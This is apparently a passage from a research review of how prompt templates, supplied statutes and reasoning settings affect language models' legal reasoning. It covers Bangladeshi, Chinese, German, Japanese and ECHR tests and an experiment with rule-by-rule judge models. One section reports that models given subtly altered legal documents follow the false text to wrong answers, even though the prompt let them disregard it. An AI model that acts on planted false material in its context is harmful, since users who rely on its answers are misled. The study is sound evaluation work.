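Their best evidence of sounder reasoning comes from a legal reviewer who rated 400 cases without knowing which model had written each analysis. The reviewer compared a 7B model after imitation with the same model after the full method. Both usually followed the four steps, so the format can't explain much of the difference. The share of analyses rated satisfactory rose from 63% to 83% for statutes and from 58% to 79% for charges. These are one person's opinions, though three experts who later rated 800 cases broadly agreed with the automatic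 consistency scores, with rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.72. The imitation model's results also show that a model can follow the structure and reach correct outcomes without sound reasoning. It included all four steps in 92% of its answers on the full test set and scored 0.871 on charges, yet the reviewer rejected its explanation of the charge in 42% of the sampled cases.

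## What supplying the relevant law adds

When DeepSeek-R1 cited the wrong version of the Securities Law in Qu's case, it was relying on its training, because no prompt in that experiment included any law. The Yunnan system supplied law, and its basic knowledge graph improved the models' citations but not their reasoning. Two studies from 2026 are easier to interpret. One gave small models the statute they needed, and the other gave stronger models only a reminder to check which version of the statute applied.

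### The same questions with and without the statute

Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, put 150 multiple-choice questions about Bangladeshi law to six small models, the largest with about 5 billion parameters. Half the questions were in Bangla and half in English. GPT-5.6 Luna drafted them, the team checked them, and two legally trained reviewers later confirmed every answer. Each model answered under three conditions:

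- with no law in the prompt
- with the *governing section*, the one that settles the question, and four other sections of the same act
- with five sections of the same act but not the governing one.

The instructions were the same each time and contained no reasoning steps. The team ended each prompt with "FINAL ANSWER: (" and recorded which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability of coming next, so the models didn't write an analysis.

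Reading the answer letter directly keeps formatting out of the score. In a separate test on bar exam questions, the team trained Qwen3.5-2B further on legal questions. Its accuracy seemed to rise by 50 points when a program accepted only answers in the exact required format, but the gain was 3 points when the team read the letter directly. The original model had often ranked the right option first but rarely wrote it in the required format.

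Small models also tend to favour certain positions in a list, regardless of the options' content, so the team reported two scores. *Fixed-order accuracy* is the share of questions a model gets right with the options in one order. *Strict consistency* is the share it gets right every time as the four options are moved through all four positions. Random guessing would score $(1/4)^4$, or 0.39%, on strict consistency, and a model that always chose A would score zero.

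| Model | Fixed order, no law → law (%) | Change | Strict, no law → law (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.7 → 63.3 | +6.7 | 28.7 → 27.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 58.0 → 74.7 | +16.7 | 38.7 → 57.3 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.3 → 84.7 | +11.3 | 50.7 → 68.0 | +17.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 76.7 → 88.0 | +11.3 | 57.3 → 76.7 | +19.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 79.3 → 92.7 | +13.3 | 70.0 → 84.7 | +14.7 |
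| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.7 → 98.7 | +12.0 | 76.7 → 94.0 | +17.3 |

The governing section raised fixed-order accuracy for all six models. With it, Llama-3.2-1B got ten more questions right in the original order, but two fewer right in all four orders. An invented set of three questions shows how both can happen:

| Question | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right in all four orders | Right in the original order and two others |
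| 2 | Wrong in all four orders | Right in the original order and one other |
| 3 | Wrong in all four orders | Wrong in all four orders |

Fixed-order accuracy rises from one question in three to two in three, while strict consistency falls from one in three to zero. The statute still helps slightly, since the model is right in five of the twelve attempts instead of four. But the effect is too weak to overcome the model's bias toward certain answer positions, so a user who listed the options differently could lose the benefit.

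The 95% interval for Llama-3.2-1B's change on the strict measure runs from −7.3 to +4.7 points, so supplying the law may not have hurt its performance. The other five models improved more on the strict measure than in the fixed order, so the statute made their answers more stable as well as more often right.

The third condition was an ablation in which the team replaced the governing section with another from the same act. The five models that had benefited from the governing section lost 8.0 to 15.3 points of strict consistency. Gemma-4-E2B fell back to its score with no law. Qwen3.5-0.8B kept 10.7 of its 18.7-point gain, perhaps because neighbouring sections helped it rule out wrong options.

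Mahadi and colleagues also tested whether the extra training taught the models to make better use of the law. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's strict score by 14.4 points with the law in the prompt, but by 16.2 without it, so the model had improved without getting more from the statute. The same comparison would work for a template:

$$(\text{template}_{\text{law}}-\text{template}_{\text{no law}})-(\text{plain}_{\text{law}}-\text{plain}_{\text{no law}})$$

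A positive result would mean that the template helped the model use the law it was given. The results for the extra training ranged from −1.8 to +5.1 points, and every confidence interval included zero.

### Models that know the law, and models that can't apply it

Supplying a statute can't add much if the model has already learned its content. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model answered 278 of 300 three-option questions correctly with no law in the prompt and 283 with the correct article included. The difference could easily be due to chance.

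Open-ended questions leave far more room for improvement, but the gains are still modest. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested models on essay questions from the exam. Providing statutes chosen by experts raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 30.4% to 37.1%, while that of OpenAI's o3 rose only from 29.4% to 30.5%.

Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, ran a larger test on 81 practice cases for the German state examination. Each case requires a complete legal opinion, and the reference solutions cite 52 provisions on average. When the team supplied the text of nearly all those provisions, the scores of seven models rose by about 2 to 6 points out of 100. Three model judges graded the opinions, with no human grades to check them against.

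Even with the right provisions in the prompt, none of the seven models cited more than 41.4% of them. Their highest score was 47.9, while Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 without being given any statutes. So for most of the seven, finding the law was only a small part of the difficulty.

The prompts that supplied the law also included advice on how to use it, which could have caused some of the gain. To test this, the team removed the text of the provisions but kept their names and the advice. The three models tested this way had gained 4.1, 5.4 and 5.9 points with the full text. With only the names and advice, their scores changed by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, so naming the relevant provisions barely helped models that couldn't recall or apply them.

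### Which version of the law applies?

Suppose the legislature shortened the deadline in section 12 from 60 days to 30 on 1 August, after Mara's landlord had sent his list, and the dispute reached court in September. New law generally doesn't apply to earlier events, a principle called *non-retroactivity*. The 60-day deadline would still apply to the landlord, so his list would be on time and he could keep the $400. A model that applied the current section 12 would get the case wrong, however carefully it checked the exception.

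Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, call this task Temporal Applicable-Law Determination, or TALD. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes in January 2021, but courts still apply the old ones to many earlier events. Half the judgments cite the old law and half the new. The model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and lists the provisions that apply. Its score for a case is:

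$$\text{TALD}=\frac{\text{provisions the model names in the correct version}}{\text{provisions that the model, the court or both name}}$$

If the court applied two old provisions, a model that named one correctly, gave the new version of the other and added an irrelevant third would score 1/3.

All nine models in the main test scored more than 0.70 when the new law governed the case, but less than 0.25 when the old law did. Between 69% and 94% of their errors, weighted by case, came from citing the Civil Code where an older statute governed. Ignorance of the law doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the models could identify which statute a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time when given its text. They also correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the rules on retroactivity, though there were only 16.

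More reasoning helped some models a little. GPT-5.4 scored 0.021 on old-law cases with reasoning switched off and 0.237 at its high setting, a large relative gain but still a very low score. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.03 at every setting. The version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length scored 0.020, while the version without that training scored 0.292. A model can reason at length and still apply the wrong statute if it never considers the date.

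The team then added hints to the instructions. In the weak hint, they told the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and "issues of retroactivity". This hint didn't specify which version of the law to choose or how to choose it. The strong hint added the general rule that new law doesn't govern earlier events, along with the main exceptions, such as when the new law better protects people's rights or covers something the old law left out.

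| Model and setting | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |
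| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 0.020 | 0.350 | 0.395 |

For GPT-5.4, low reasoning alone added 0.061 and the weak hint alone added 0.066. Together they added 0.423, more than three times the sum of their separate effects. The weak hint gave the model a question to reason about, and reasoning let it work out the answer. The strong hint added only another 0.012, which fits the finding that the models already knew the rules. However, Qwen3-30B without reasoning did worse with either hint.

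The team also measured how uncertain four models, run on its own computers, were about the next word when their reasoning mentioned versions of the law. With the strong hint, this uncertainty (the entropy of the model's predictions) rose from 0.315 to 0.462 for Qwen3-30B, roughly the change from a 90–10 choice between two words to an 83–17 choice. The hint may have made the model reconsider a version of the law it would otherwise have taken for granted, but uncertainty about words is only indirect evidence of that.

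A bigger gap in the evidence is that Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases. A hint that pushed models towards older law would raise those scores too, while causing new mistakes on new-law cases. Results for newer models, tested without hints, show that such a trade-off is possible. Switching on low reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on old-law cases from 0.124 to 0.406 but lowered its score on new-law cases from 0.788 to 0.688. We would need to see the hints tested on both kinds of case before calling them an improvement in legal reasoning.

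A Korean test supports the idea that reasoning helps once the prompt directs a model to the date. In *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) described a change in the law and asked when the events and the trial must have taken place for a court to reach a given result. On cases under the earlier law, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 5.3% with minimal reasoning to 42.7% with low reasoning and 50.0% with medium. Unlike the Chinese prompts without hints, these questions stated the change in the law and asked directly about timing.

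Models sometimes favour the older law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered every question about basic Indian contract law correctly but only seven of ten on recent developments, chiefly a 2018 amendment. Its errors tended to repeat the law from before the amendment. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes a similar result from LawShift, a test of amended Chinese statutes, where models relied on outdated law from their training. Perhaps models favour whichever version is more common in their training text. In any case, a template should tell the model to check the date, without telling it which version to prefer.

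### Content, reminders and order

These experiments suggest that a staged prompt can add three different things, which most tests of templates mix together.

| What the prompt adds | Example for Mara's case | Who should benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The text of section 12, before and after the amendment | A model that doesn't know the section |
| A reminder | "Check which version was in force when Mara moved out" | A model that knows both versions but wouldn't ask |
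| An order | "State the rule, apply it, then conclude" | A model that answers before it has done the analysis |

The Bangladeshi test changed only the content. The weak hint in the Chinese test was little more than a reminder, and the strong hint added some content. Neither study tested an order of writing, which is almost all that IRAC headings supply. Under "Rule", a model could write out the 30-day version of section 12 and then apply it without error.

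The expert steps for insider-trading cases gave the model a sequence to follow and some reminders. They included an instruction to discuss the applicable law, but did not mention that the law might have changed. In Qu's case, one sentence about dates might have helped R1 more than all six steps, although nobody has tested this.

A reminder works only if the model already knows the rule it points to. The Chinese hints helped because most of the models knew the rules on retroactivity, while the names of the German provisions did not help because the models tested there needed the text. A template designer could find out which kind of help a model needs by asking it about the rule on its own. If it answers correctly but ignores the rule in a full case, a reminder is the simpler fix to try first.

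### When the supplied law is wrong

Models that rely on legal text in the prompt may also do so when that text is wrong. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for instance by repealing it. Models received no documents, the correct documents, or documents with subtle changes to details such as dates, scope or the relation between the acts. The prompt allowed them to disregard material that seemed misleading.

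| Model | No documents (%) | Correct documents (%) | Altered documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

With the altered documents, three of the four models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the false text led them to particular wrong answers. The models that scored highest with the correct documents lost the most accuracy with the altered ones. In a separate run with GPT-OSS 20B, altering just a fifth of the material lowered accuracy to 35.7%, compared with 88.4% on the correct documents.

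This test is harsh because the changes were meant to be hard to spot, and a lawyer who had only the altered document might well reach the same wrong answer. But GPT-OSS 120B could answer 62.6% of the questions from memory, so in many cases the altered documents must have led it to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have given the right one. Allowing the model to disregard misleading text was evidently not enough to prevent this.

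Irrelevant law did less damage. When Mahadi and colleagues added unrelated sections to 199 bar exam questions, all six original models lost between 1 and 5 points of strict consistency in English, while four of the six gained slightly in Bangla. In the German test, Zubaer and colleagues found that padding the correct provisions with irrelevant ones removed much of the gain for some models and almost none for others. One search method found only 3.5% of the provisions that the German solutions cited, and Mistral-Small-3.2 scored 2.5 points lower with those search results than with no law.

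Incomplete law is harder for a user to notice. Jung and colleagues gave models some of the provisions needed to answer a question and asked which other provision, if any, was required. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 65.1% when its reasoning setting was raised from minimal to low. The team suspects that the model filled the gap from memory and reasoned to a premature conclusion. The questions came from only 22 legal consultations, so a drop of this size could be due to chance.

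A database of current statutes can be accurate and still supply the wrong law for a case. If the landlord's lawyer pasted today's section 12 into a template, the model would receive a real statute with the wrong deadline for Mara's case, which would reinforce any bias it had toward newer law. Most published tests would not catch the mistake. *NitiBench+* (2026) reviewed 53 legal benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, nine record which version they used, and none grades a model on choosing the right version.

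## Whether recent reasoning models still gain from a template

A template adds little if a reasoning model already makes the same checks before it answers. Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 report large gains from structured prompts, while others report almost none. Much of the difference comes from which models the researchers tested, what else their prompts changed, and whether they scored the verdict or the written analysis.

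### Gains with an expert at every step

Some of the largest gains come from a study of Taiwanese family and inheritance law. In *Unpacking Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, Yu, Huang and Shao (2025) split six essay questions from exams for judicial officers and law school applicants into 68 smaller questions, many of them yes-or-no questions or calculations. They asked four chatbots these questions both directly and with step-by-step prompting. They marked an answer wrong if it confused the family relationships, even if its result was right, so the accuracy score partly measures whether the reasoning is sound.

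The chatbots also wrote full essays, which a professor and a law student scored from 0 to 10 without knowing which chatbot or prompt had produced each one.

| Chatbot | Accuracy, direct → steps (%) | Essay score, direct → steps | Professor's gain | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 84.2 → 86.6 | 6.50 → 9.17 | +2.33 | +3.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.3 → 94.5 | 6.12 → 8.04 | +1.00 | +2.83 |
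| Copilot | 82.2 → 86.4 | 5.83 → 7.42 | +1.17 | +2.00 |
| Grok 3 | 84.3 → 89.5 | 6.25 → 8.08 | +1.50 | +2.17 |

ChatGPT had the smallest gain in accuracy, which could easily be due to chance, and the largest gain in essay score. The student saw more improvement than the professor in all four chatbots. Both patterns would make sense if the steps improved the presentation more than the legal content, although the essays and the short questions test different things. Yu, Huang and Shao report that the essays improved in coverage of the issues and clarity of reasoning, but the scorers gave only one overall mark, so the scores can't confirm that.

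The steps also gave the chatbots much more help than a template would. A legal expert confirmed or corrected the chatbot's answer at each stage, and the chatbot then wrote its essay from the verified results. In Mara's case, this would be like a lawyer telling the model that a text message counts as writing before the model reached a conclusion. Kang and colleagues' students gave ChatGPT similar help. At least three of the four chatbots ran on ordinary chat models, not reasoning models.

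Even with this help, some of the law was wrong. On a question about a divorce that was invalid because of a formal defect, Gemini's direct answer cited an article about fraud. Its step-by-step answer found the defect and cited the right article, but left out another key provision and didn't clearly cite the rules on children born outside marriage.

The published averages are also somewhat inconsistent. The essay scores rise from 6.2 to 8.2 when averaged by chatbot, but from 4.9 to 6.9 when averaged by question. The gain is 2 points either way, so the discrepancy affects the level of the scores more than the comparison.

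*A Reusable Prompting Framework for Applying Large Language Models to Legal Tasks* (Sriram, Vijayaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on a wider range of tasks: statutory interpretation, contract review, case summaries, legal questions and clause extraction. The framework combines task templates with an assigned role, examples, chain of thought and "context-layered" reasoning. It did better than both less structured prompts and a baseline that retrieved relevant text for the model. The gains were largest for statutory interpretation and legal questions.

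The retrieval baseline is useful because it tests whether extra text alone would do as well. But the prompt combines roles, examples, context and reasoning steps, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. It might have been the examples alone, since solved questions were the best prompt in one of the Japanese bar exam tests.

Sriram and colleagues also measured a "legal hallucination rate", using a rubric for unsupported or incorrect legal claims. This is a closer measure of soundness than ROUGE. Under the rubric, a claim that section 12 allows only 14 days should count as an error even if the model's verdict was right. Leaving out the exception wouldn't count, because an omission is not a false claim. The chain-of-thought and context-layered prompts had the lowest rates.

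The team calculated confidence intervals from repeated runs. The intervals are good evidence of how much a score varies when the same model answers the same questions again, but they don't measure how much the gain would change with a different set of questions.

### No gain on the LSAT

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested prompts on the admission test for US law schools. The eight models were all reasoning models, and each answered 1,037 multiple-choice questions with three prompts:

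- *Minimal:* the question, with "What is the answer?"
- *Structured:* the role of an LSAT instructor with a perfect score, and five steps to follow. For logic questions, these were to find the conclusion and premises, name the type of reasoning, find the gap, reject each wrong option with a reason, and check the choice.
- *Answer only:* an instruction to reply with one letter and nothing else.

| Model | Minimal (%) | Structured (%) | Answer only (%) | Comparisons shown to be equivalent |
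|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 0 of 9 |

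The last column comes from *equivalence testing*. An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference simply because the test is too small, so a failure doesn't show that two prompts work equally well. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides which differences are too small to matter, in this case anything under 2 percentage points. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between two prompts, the data must then rule out both of these possibilities:

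$$\Delta\le -2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta\ge +2$$

The two prompts count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in their scores lies between −2 and +2 points. For GPT-5, the structured prompt scored 0.2 points below the minimal one. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the interval runs from about −1.0 to +0.6, so the prompts count as equivalent. Distill 7B gained 1.2 points with the structured prompt, but its interval runs from about −2.4 to +4.8, so the prompt might have helped a little, hurt a little or done nothing.

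GPT-5's result is weak evidence about whether the template helps, because the model already scored 98.8% with the minimal prompt and could have gained at most 1.2 points. The test could still show that the template did no serious harm. The two small models are more informative because they had about 40 points of room to improve. Their results don't rule out a small benefit, but they make a large one unlikely.

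Small tests can easily mislead. Ku also ran the three prompts on a single 77-question LSAT from April 2025. Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt, 59.7% with the structured one and 70.1% when it gave only a letter. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set of 1,037 questions. Many of the legal experiments that report gains used about as many questions as the smaller test.

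### The thinking phase did the work

The models' thinking phase stayed on under all three LSAT prompts, so a model told to reply with one letter could still reason at length first. This probably explains why the instruction hurt performance so little.

Ku then switched thinking off for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two models that allowed it. GPT-5's score fell by 5.2 points on the April 2025 test and 3.4 on the larger set, while Claude's fell by 7.8 and 2.5. GPT-5 answered 38 questions correctly only when thinking was on, and three only when it was off. Claude lost 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension.

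The template made no difference for these models, though reasoning did. Ku does not report testing the structured prompt with thinking switched off, so it is unclear whether a template can replace the thinking phase. The answer would matter to anyone who turns reasoning down to save time or money.

The LSAT also requires no legal knowledge. In one question, a researcher argues that Massachusetts did not issue the first paper currency outside China in 1690, because New France had paid soldiers with playing cards in 1685. The argument works if the cards were made of paper, which is the same kind of missing premise as "a text message counts as writing" in Mara's case. The LSAT prints the premise as one of five options, but a lawyer has to notice that it is missing and then find out whether the law supports it. A template might help with those tasks even if it can't help with the LSAT.

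### One question more or less in Japanese civil law

Questions from the Japanese bar exam do require the model to apply law, though the prompt supplies it. In one example, under the supplied article, a person under guardianship can cancel most transactions but not purchases of daily necessities. The model must decide whether a guardian may cancel such a purchase, and it will get this wrong if it ignores the exception.

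*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes the entry that came first on this task in the COLIEE 2026 competition. The team wrote several prompts in Japanese. The *concise* prompt requires only a verdict based on the article. The *standard* prompt lists five checks, including exceptions, negations and words such as "all" and "any". The *strict* prompt requires six steps in a fixed order, and the *IRAC* prompt gives the four usual headings.

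*L-MAD* also compares a direct prompt with IRAC, as a baseline for its debates between models. The table shows both sets of results.

| Study | Model | Prompts compared | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLIEE entry, 258 questions | Llama-3.3-70B | Concise → strict | 80.2 → 80.6 |
| COLIEE entry, 258 questions | Qwen3-235B | Standard → IRAC | 84.1 → 84.5 |
| L-MAD, 264 questions | Qwen3-32B | Direct → IRAC | 89.2 → 88.7 |
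| L-MAD, 264 questions | Qwen3-30B | Direct → IRAC | 80.9 → 80.7 |
| L-MAD, 264 questions | Qwen3-8B | Direct → IRAC | 81.6 → 82.7 |
| L-MAD, 264 questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Direct → IRAC | 71.9 → 73.1 |

Each difference in the COLIEE entry is one question out of 258. In L-MAD, the two small models gained about three questions and the larger ones lost about one or fewer. None of these differences is clear evidence that a template helps or hurts. The scores in both studies left plenty of room for improvement, unlike the top LSAT scores.

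However, both studies are imperfect tests of a template. The standard COLIEE prompt is already a list of legal checks, so the Qwen comparison is between two templates. In L-MAD, the IRAC prompt names the four stages in one line, then has the model give its verdict first and a brief reason afterwards. The written analysis comes too late to affect the verdict, unless the model reasons before answering.

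Prompts with similar accuracy can also get different questions right. When Alshehri and colleagues took a majority vote over three prompts for Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy rose to 87.2%. A vote can beat the individual prompts only if they fail on different questions. The template's wording therefore seems to have affected which questions the model got right, with little effect on how many.

The COLIEE paper reports a far larger gain, but most of it probably came from a new model rather than from IRAC. On a related task, where the system must first find the relevant articles, accuracy rose after the competition from 79.3% (65 of 82 correct) to 91.5% (75 of 82). Alshehri and colleagues had replaced Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-235B and introduced the IRAC prompt at the same time. When they tested IRAC against the standard prompt on the same model, it added only one correct answer.

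Another of their results shows that prompts can still matter a great deal. In a task about Canadian case law, the model had to pick the paragraphs of an earlier case that supported a given decision. The original prompt limited it to one paragraph, although the average test case had almost three correct ones. Once the prompt allowed several, DeepSeek-V3's F1 score rose from 0.338 to 0.549. The change corrected the definition of the task rather than teaching the model to reason. Studies of reasoning steps usually keep that part of the template fixed.

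### Better analysis and the same verdicts

An improvement in a model's analysis may not show in its verdict scores. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) measured both the verdicts and the analysis of GPT-5.4, a much more recent reasoning model than those in the LSAT test. They used freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court asks four questions in such cases: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

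The first prompt gave GPT-5.4 the facts and asked for an assessment and a decision. The second added the four steps, written by a legal expert. The third had the model derive its own steps from the court's official guide to the subject and then apply them. Three senior law students compared the answers with the court's reasoning and rated how fully each answer covered each step, from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing.

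| Prompt | Steps present | Coverage (0–5) | Conciseness (1–5) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 96% | 3.95 | 3.87 | 82% |
| Expert steps | 100% | 4.45 | 4.38 | 77% |
| Steps from the guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.10 | 77% |

GPT-5.4 nearly always followed the court's test without being told to. It most often skipped the lawfulness step, which was missing from about one in ten answers. Because a missing step scores zero, filling these gaps accounted for about a third of the gain in coverage from the expert steps. The rest came from fuller treatment of steps the model already included.

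That looks like a real improvement in the written analysis. The answers with expert steps were 28% shorter on average than those without, so length doesn't explain the gain. Expert steps made DeepSeek-R1's answers less coherent in the insider-trading cases, but not GPT-5.4's. However, the students often differed by a point on the same answer, and they judged coverage against the four steps listed in the expert prompt.

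The accuracy figures are much less informative, because with only 22 cases the difference between 82% and 77% is a single case. A program that always answered "violation" would also have scored 77%. The experiment was too small to show whether the steps improved GPT-5.4's decisions. Ratings of the analysis were a poor guide to whether those decisions were right, since average coverage was 4.27 for right decisions and 4.20 for wrong ones.

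In a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, the expert prompt's steps did not stop GPT-5.4 from leaving the question of lawfulness unresolved. The model discussed it at length and wrote that the facts strongly suggested the interference was unlawful, then moved on to the next step. An unlawful interference is already a violation, so the model should have either found a violation or rejected the point. The court found the interference lawful, partly because the parties didn't dispute this, a fact the model had no way of knowing.

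Both answers the students compared in this case scored only 2 out of 5 on necessity. The court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably search large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, and GPT-5.4 missed this point both with and without the steps. A heading can prompt a model to weigh the state's reasons, but it does not supply knowledge of how a prison works.

### What a recent model can still gain

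The effect of written reasoning also depends on the task. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) compared direct answers with chain of thought on nine smaller models, using 500 questions per condition. With chain of thought, Llama-3.2-3B gained 14 points at deciding whether a contract supported a statement, but lost 21 at choosing the correct holding of a case. Seven of the nine models lost at least 8 points on the case holdings. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained on both tasks.

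*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models can check the citations in legal briefs. It runs GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, which helps isolate the effect of reasoning, and compares a baseline prompt with a "page-grounded" one. The false-positive rate is how often a model reports a detection when there is nothing to detect.

| Model | Hard cases, baseline → grounded (%) | False positives, baseline → grounded (%) |
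|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0 → 91.0 | 14.6 → 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 82.0 → 89.0 | 14.4 → 21.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 89.2 | 11.9 → 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0 → 77.3 | 5.4 → 7.1 |

Reasoning alone raised GPT-5.4's score on hard cases by 18 points. With reasoning on, the grounded prompt added only 7 more, compared with 27 when reasoning was off. It also increased false positives by almost 7 points, so the model may just have been reporting detections more often. The best result for the prompt was with Claude Opus 4.6, which gained 23 points with few extra false positives. A recent model can still benefit, particularly if its baseline is low.

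In the tests on old and new Chinese law, by contrast, reasoning made a prompt more effective. Huang and colleagues found that a short reminder about timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.13 to 0.50. The same reminder raised the score of the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B from 0.028 to 0.386, while the version without reasoning stayed at about 0.08. Across ten model settings, the rank correlation between these scores and a coding benchmark rose from 0.19 to 0.70 with the reminder, so stronger reasoners did better only after the prompt had directed them to the right question.

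Both results make sense if a prompt helps a reasoning model mainly by raising an issue it would otherwise miss. GPT-5.4 usually applied the four-part test for freedom of expression unprompted, so naming the steps could add little. But most models overlooked the date of the law until the prompt mentioned it.

Newer models could still benefit from such a reminder. Without one, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.28 to 0.32 on old-law cases at every reasoning setting, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 on new-law cases. Huang and colleagues didn't test the reminder on Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.6, so whether it would help them is unknown.

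## Rule-by-rule templates and consistent verdicts

Most of the experiments so far count right answers from a single run, so they can't show whether a template makes a model's answers more consistent. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency directly. One of its templates makes a model give a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one.

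The experiment uses 57 short rules of conduct for AI systems rather than statutes. They are simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, and include "Do not encourage self-harm", "Comply with applicable laws" and "Be warm". The task still resembles a legal one, because the model applies separately stated rules to a set of facts and combines the results by a fixed logic. In Mara's case, the landlord must repay only if two elements are both true, whereas here one broken rule is enough for an overall violation. There are also no official rulings on what "Be warm" requires, so the experiment measures whether a model's verdicts are consistent, not whether they are correct.

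### Three ways to ask about 57 rules

Six models judged 500 conversations, each containing a user's message and an AI system's reply. They could answer that the reply violated the rules ("yes"), that it didn't ("no") or that they were unsure. The team used three prompts:

- *Naive:* decide whether the reply violates any of the rules.
- *Encouraged:* go through the rules one by one while reasoning, then give only the overall verdict.
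- *Forced:* go through the rules one by one, print a verdict on each, then give the overall verdict.

The forced prompt most closely resembles a legal template with a heading for every element. The team also tested each rule in a separate call to the same model, and ran every call five times.

To test consistency, they counted "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. If $Y_C(s)$ is the overall verdict on conversation $s$ and $Y_{c_i}(s)$ is the verdict on rule $c_i$, a consistent model satisfies

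$$Y_C(s)=\max_i Y_{c_i}(s)$$

The overall verdict should therefore equal the most severe verdict on any single rule. Here is the calculation for three rules, with invented verdicts:

| Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Maximum | Overall verdict | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (1) | no (0) | unsure (½) | 1 | no (0) | No, it misses a violation |
| no (0) | unsure (½) | no (0) | ½ | unsure (½) | Yes |
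| no (0) | no (0) | no (0) | 0 | yes (1) | No, no rule supports it |

### Agreement within one response

With the forced prompt, the overall verdict almost always matched the rule verdicts in the same response, partly because the prompt tells the model how to combine them. But when Liao and colleagues compared the same overall verdicts with the verdicts from the separate calls, they found inconsistencies in 40% to 72% of conversations, depending on the model.

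The models could evidently combine verdicts, so the individual verdicts must have changed. Verdicts on between 65% and 79% of the rules shifted by a statistically significant amount, nearly all towards leniency. A model was less likely to find a violation of a rule when the rule was one of 57 than when it was alone.

In one conversation, a woman who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether she should take over driving from her drunker husband. The AI system tells her to switch seats immediately. Given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that she might be over the legal limit herself and found a violation. Given all 57 rules, it noted under the same rule that the reply encouraged safe behaviour. The note doesn't mention her drinking.

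A reader who saw only the completed form would find 57 verdicts and a conclusion that follows from them. The same caution applies to Chain of Logic, where the model writes its answer on each element and its verdict in one response. Agreement between the answers and the verdict shows that the model combined the elements correctly, but it might have judged an element differently if asked about it separately.

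Models may check each rule less carefully when the list is long. Gemma-4-31B's reasoning about the full set averaged about 1,600 tokens, or 28 per rule, roughly one sentence. In the printed examples, its reasoning about a single rule often runs to several paragraphs.

### The forced template helped some models and hurt others

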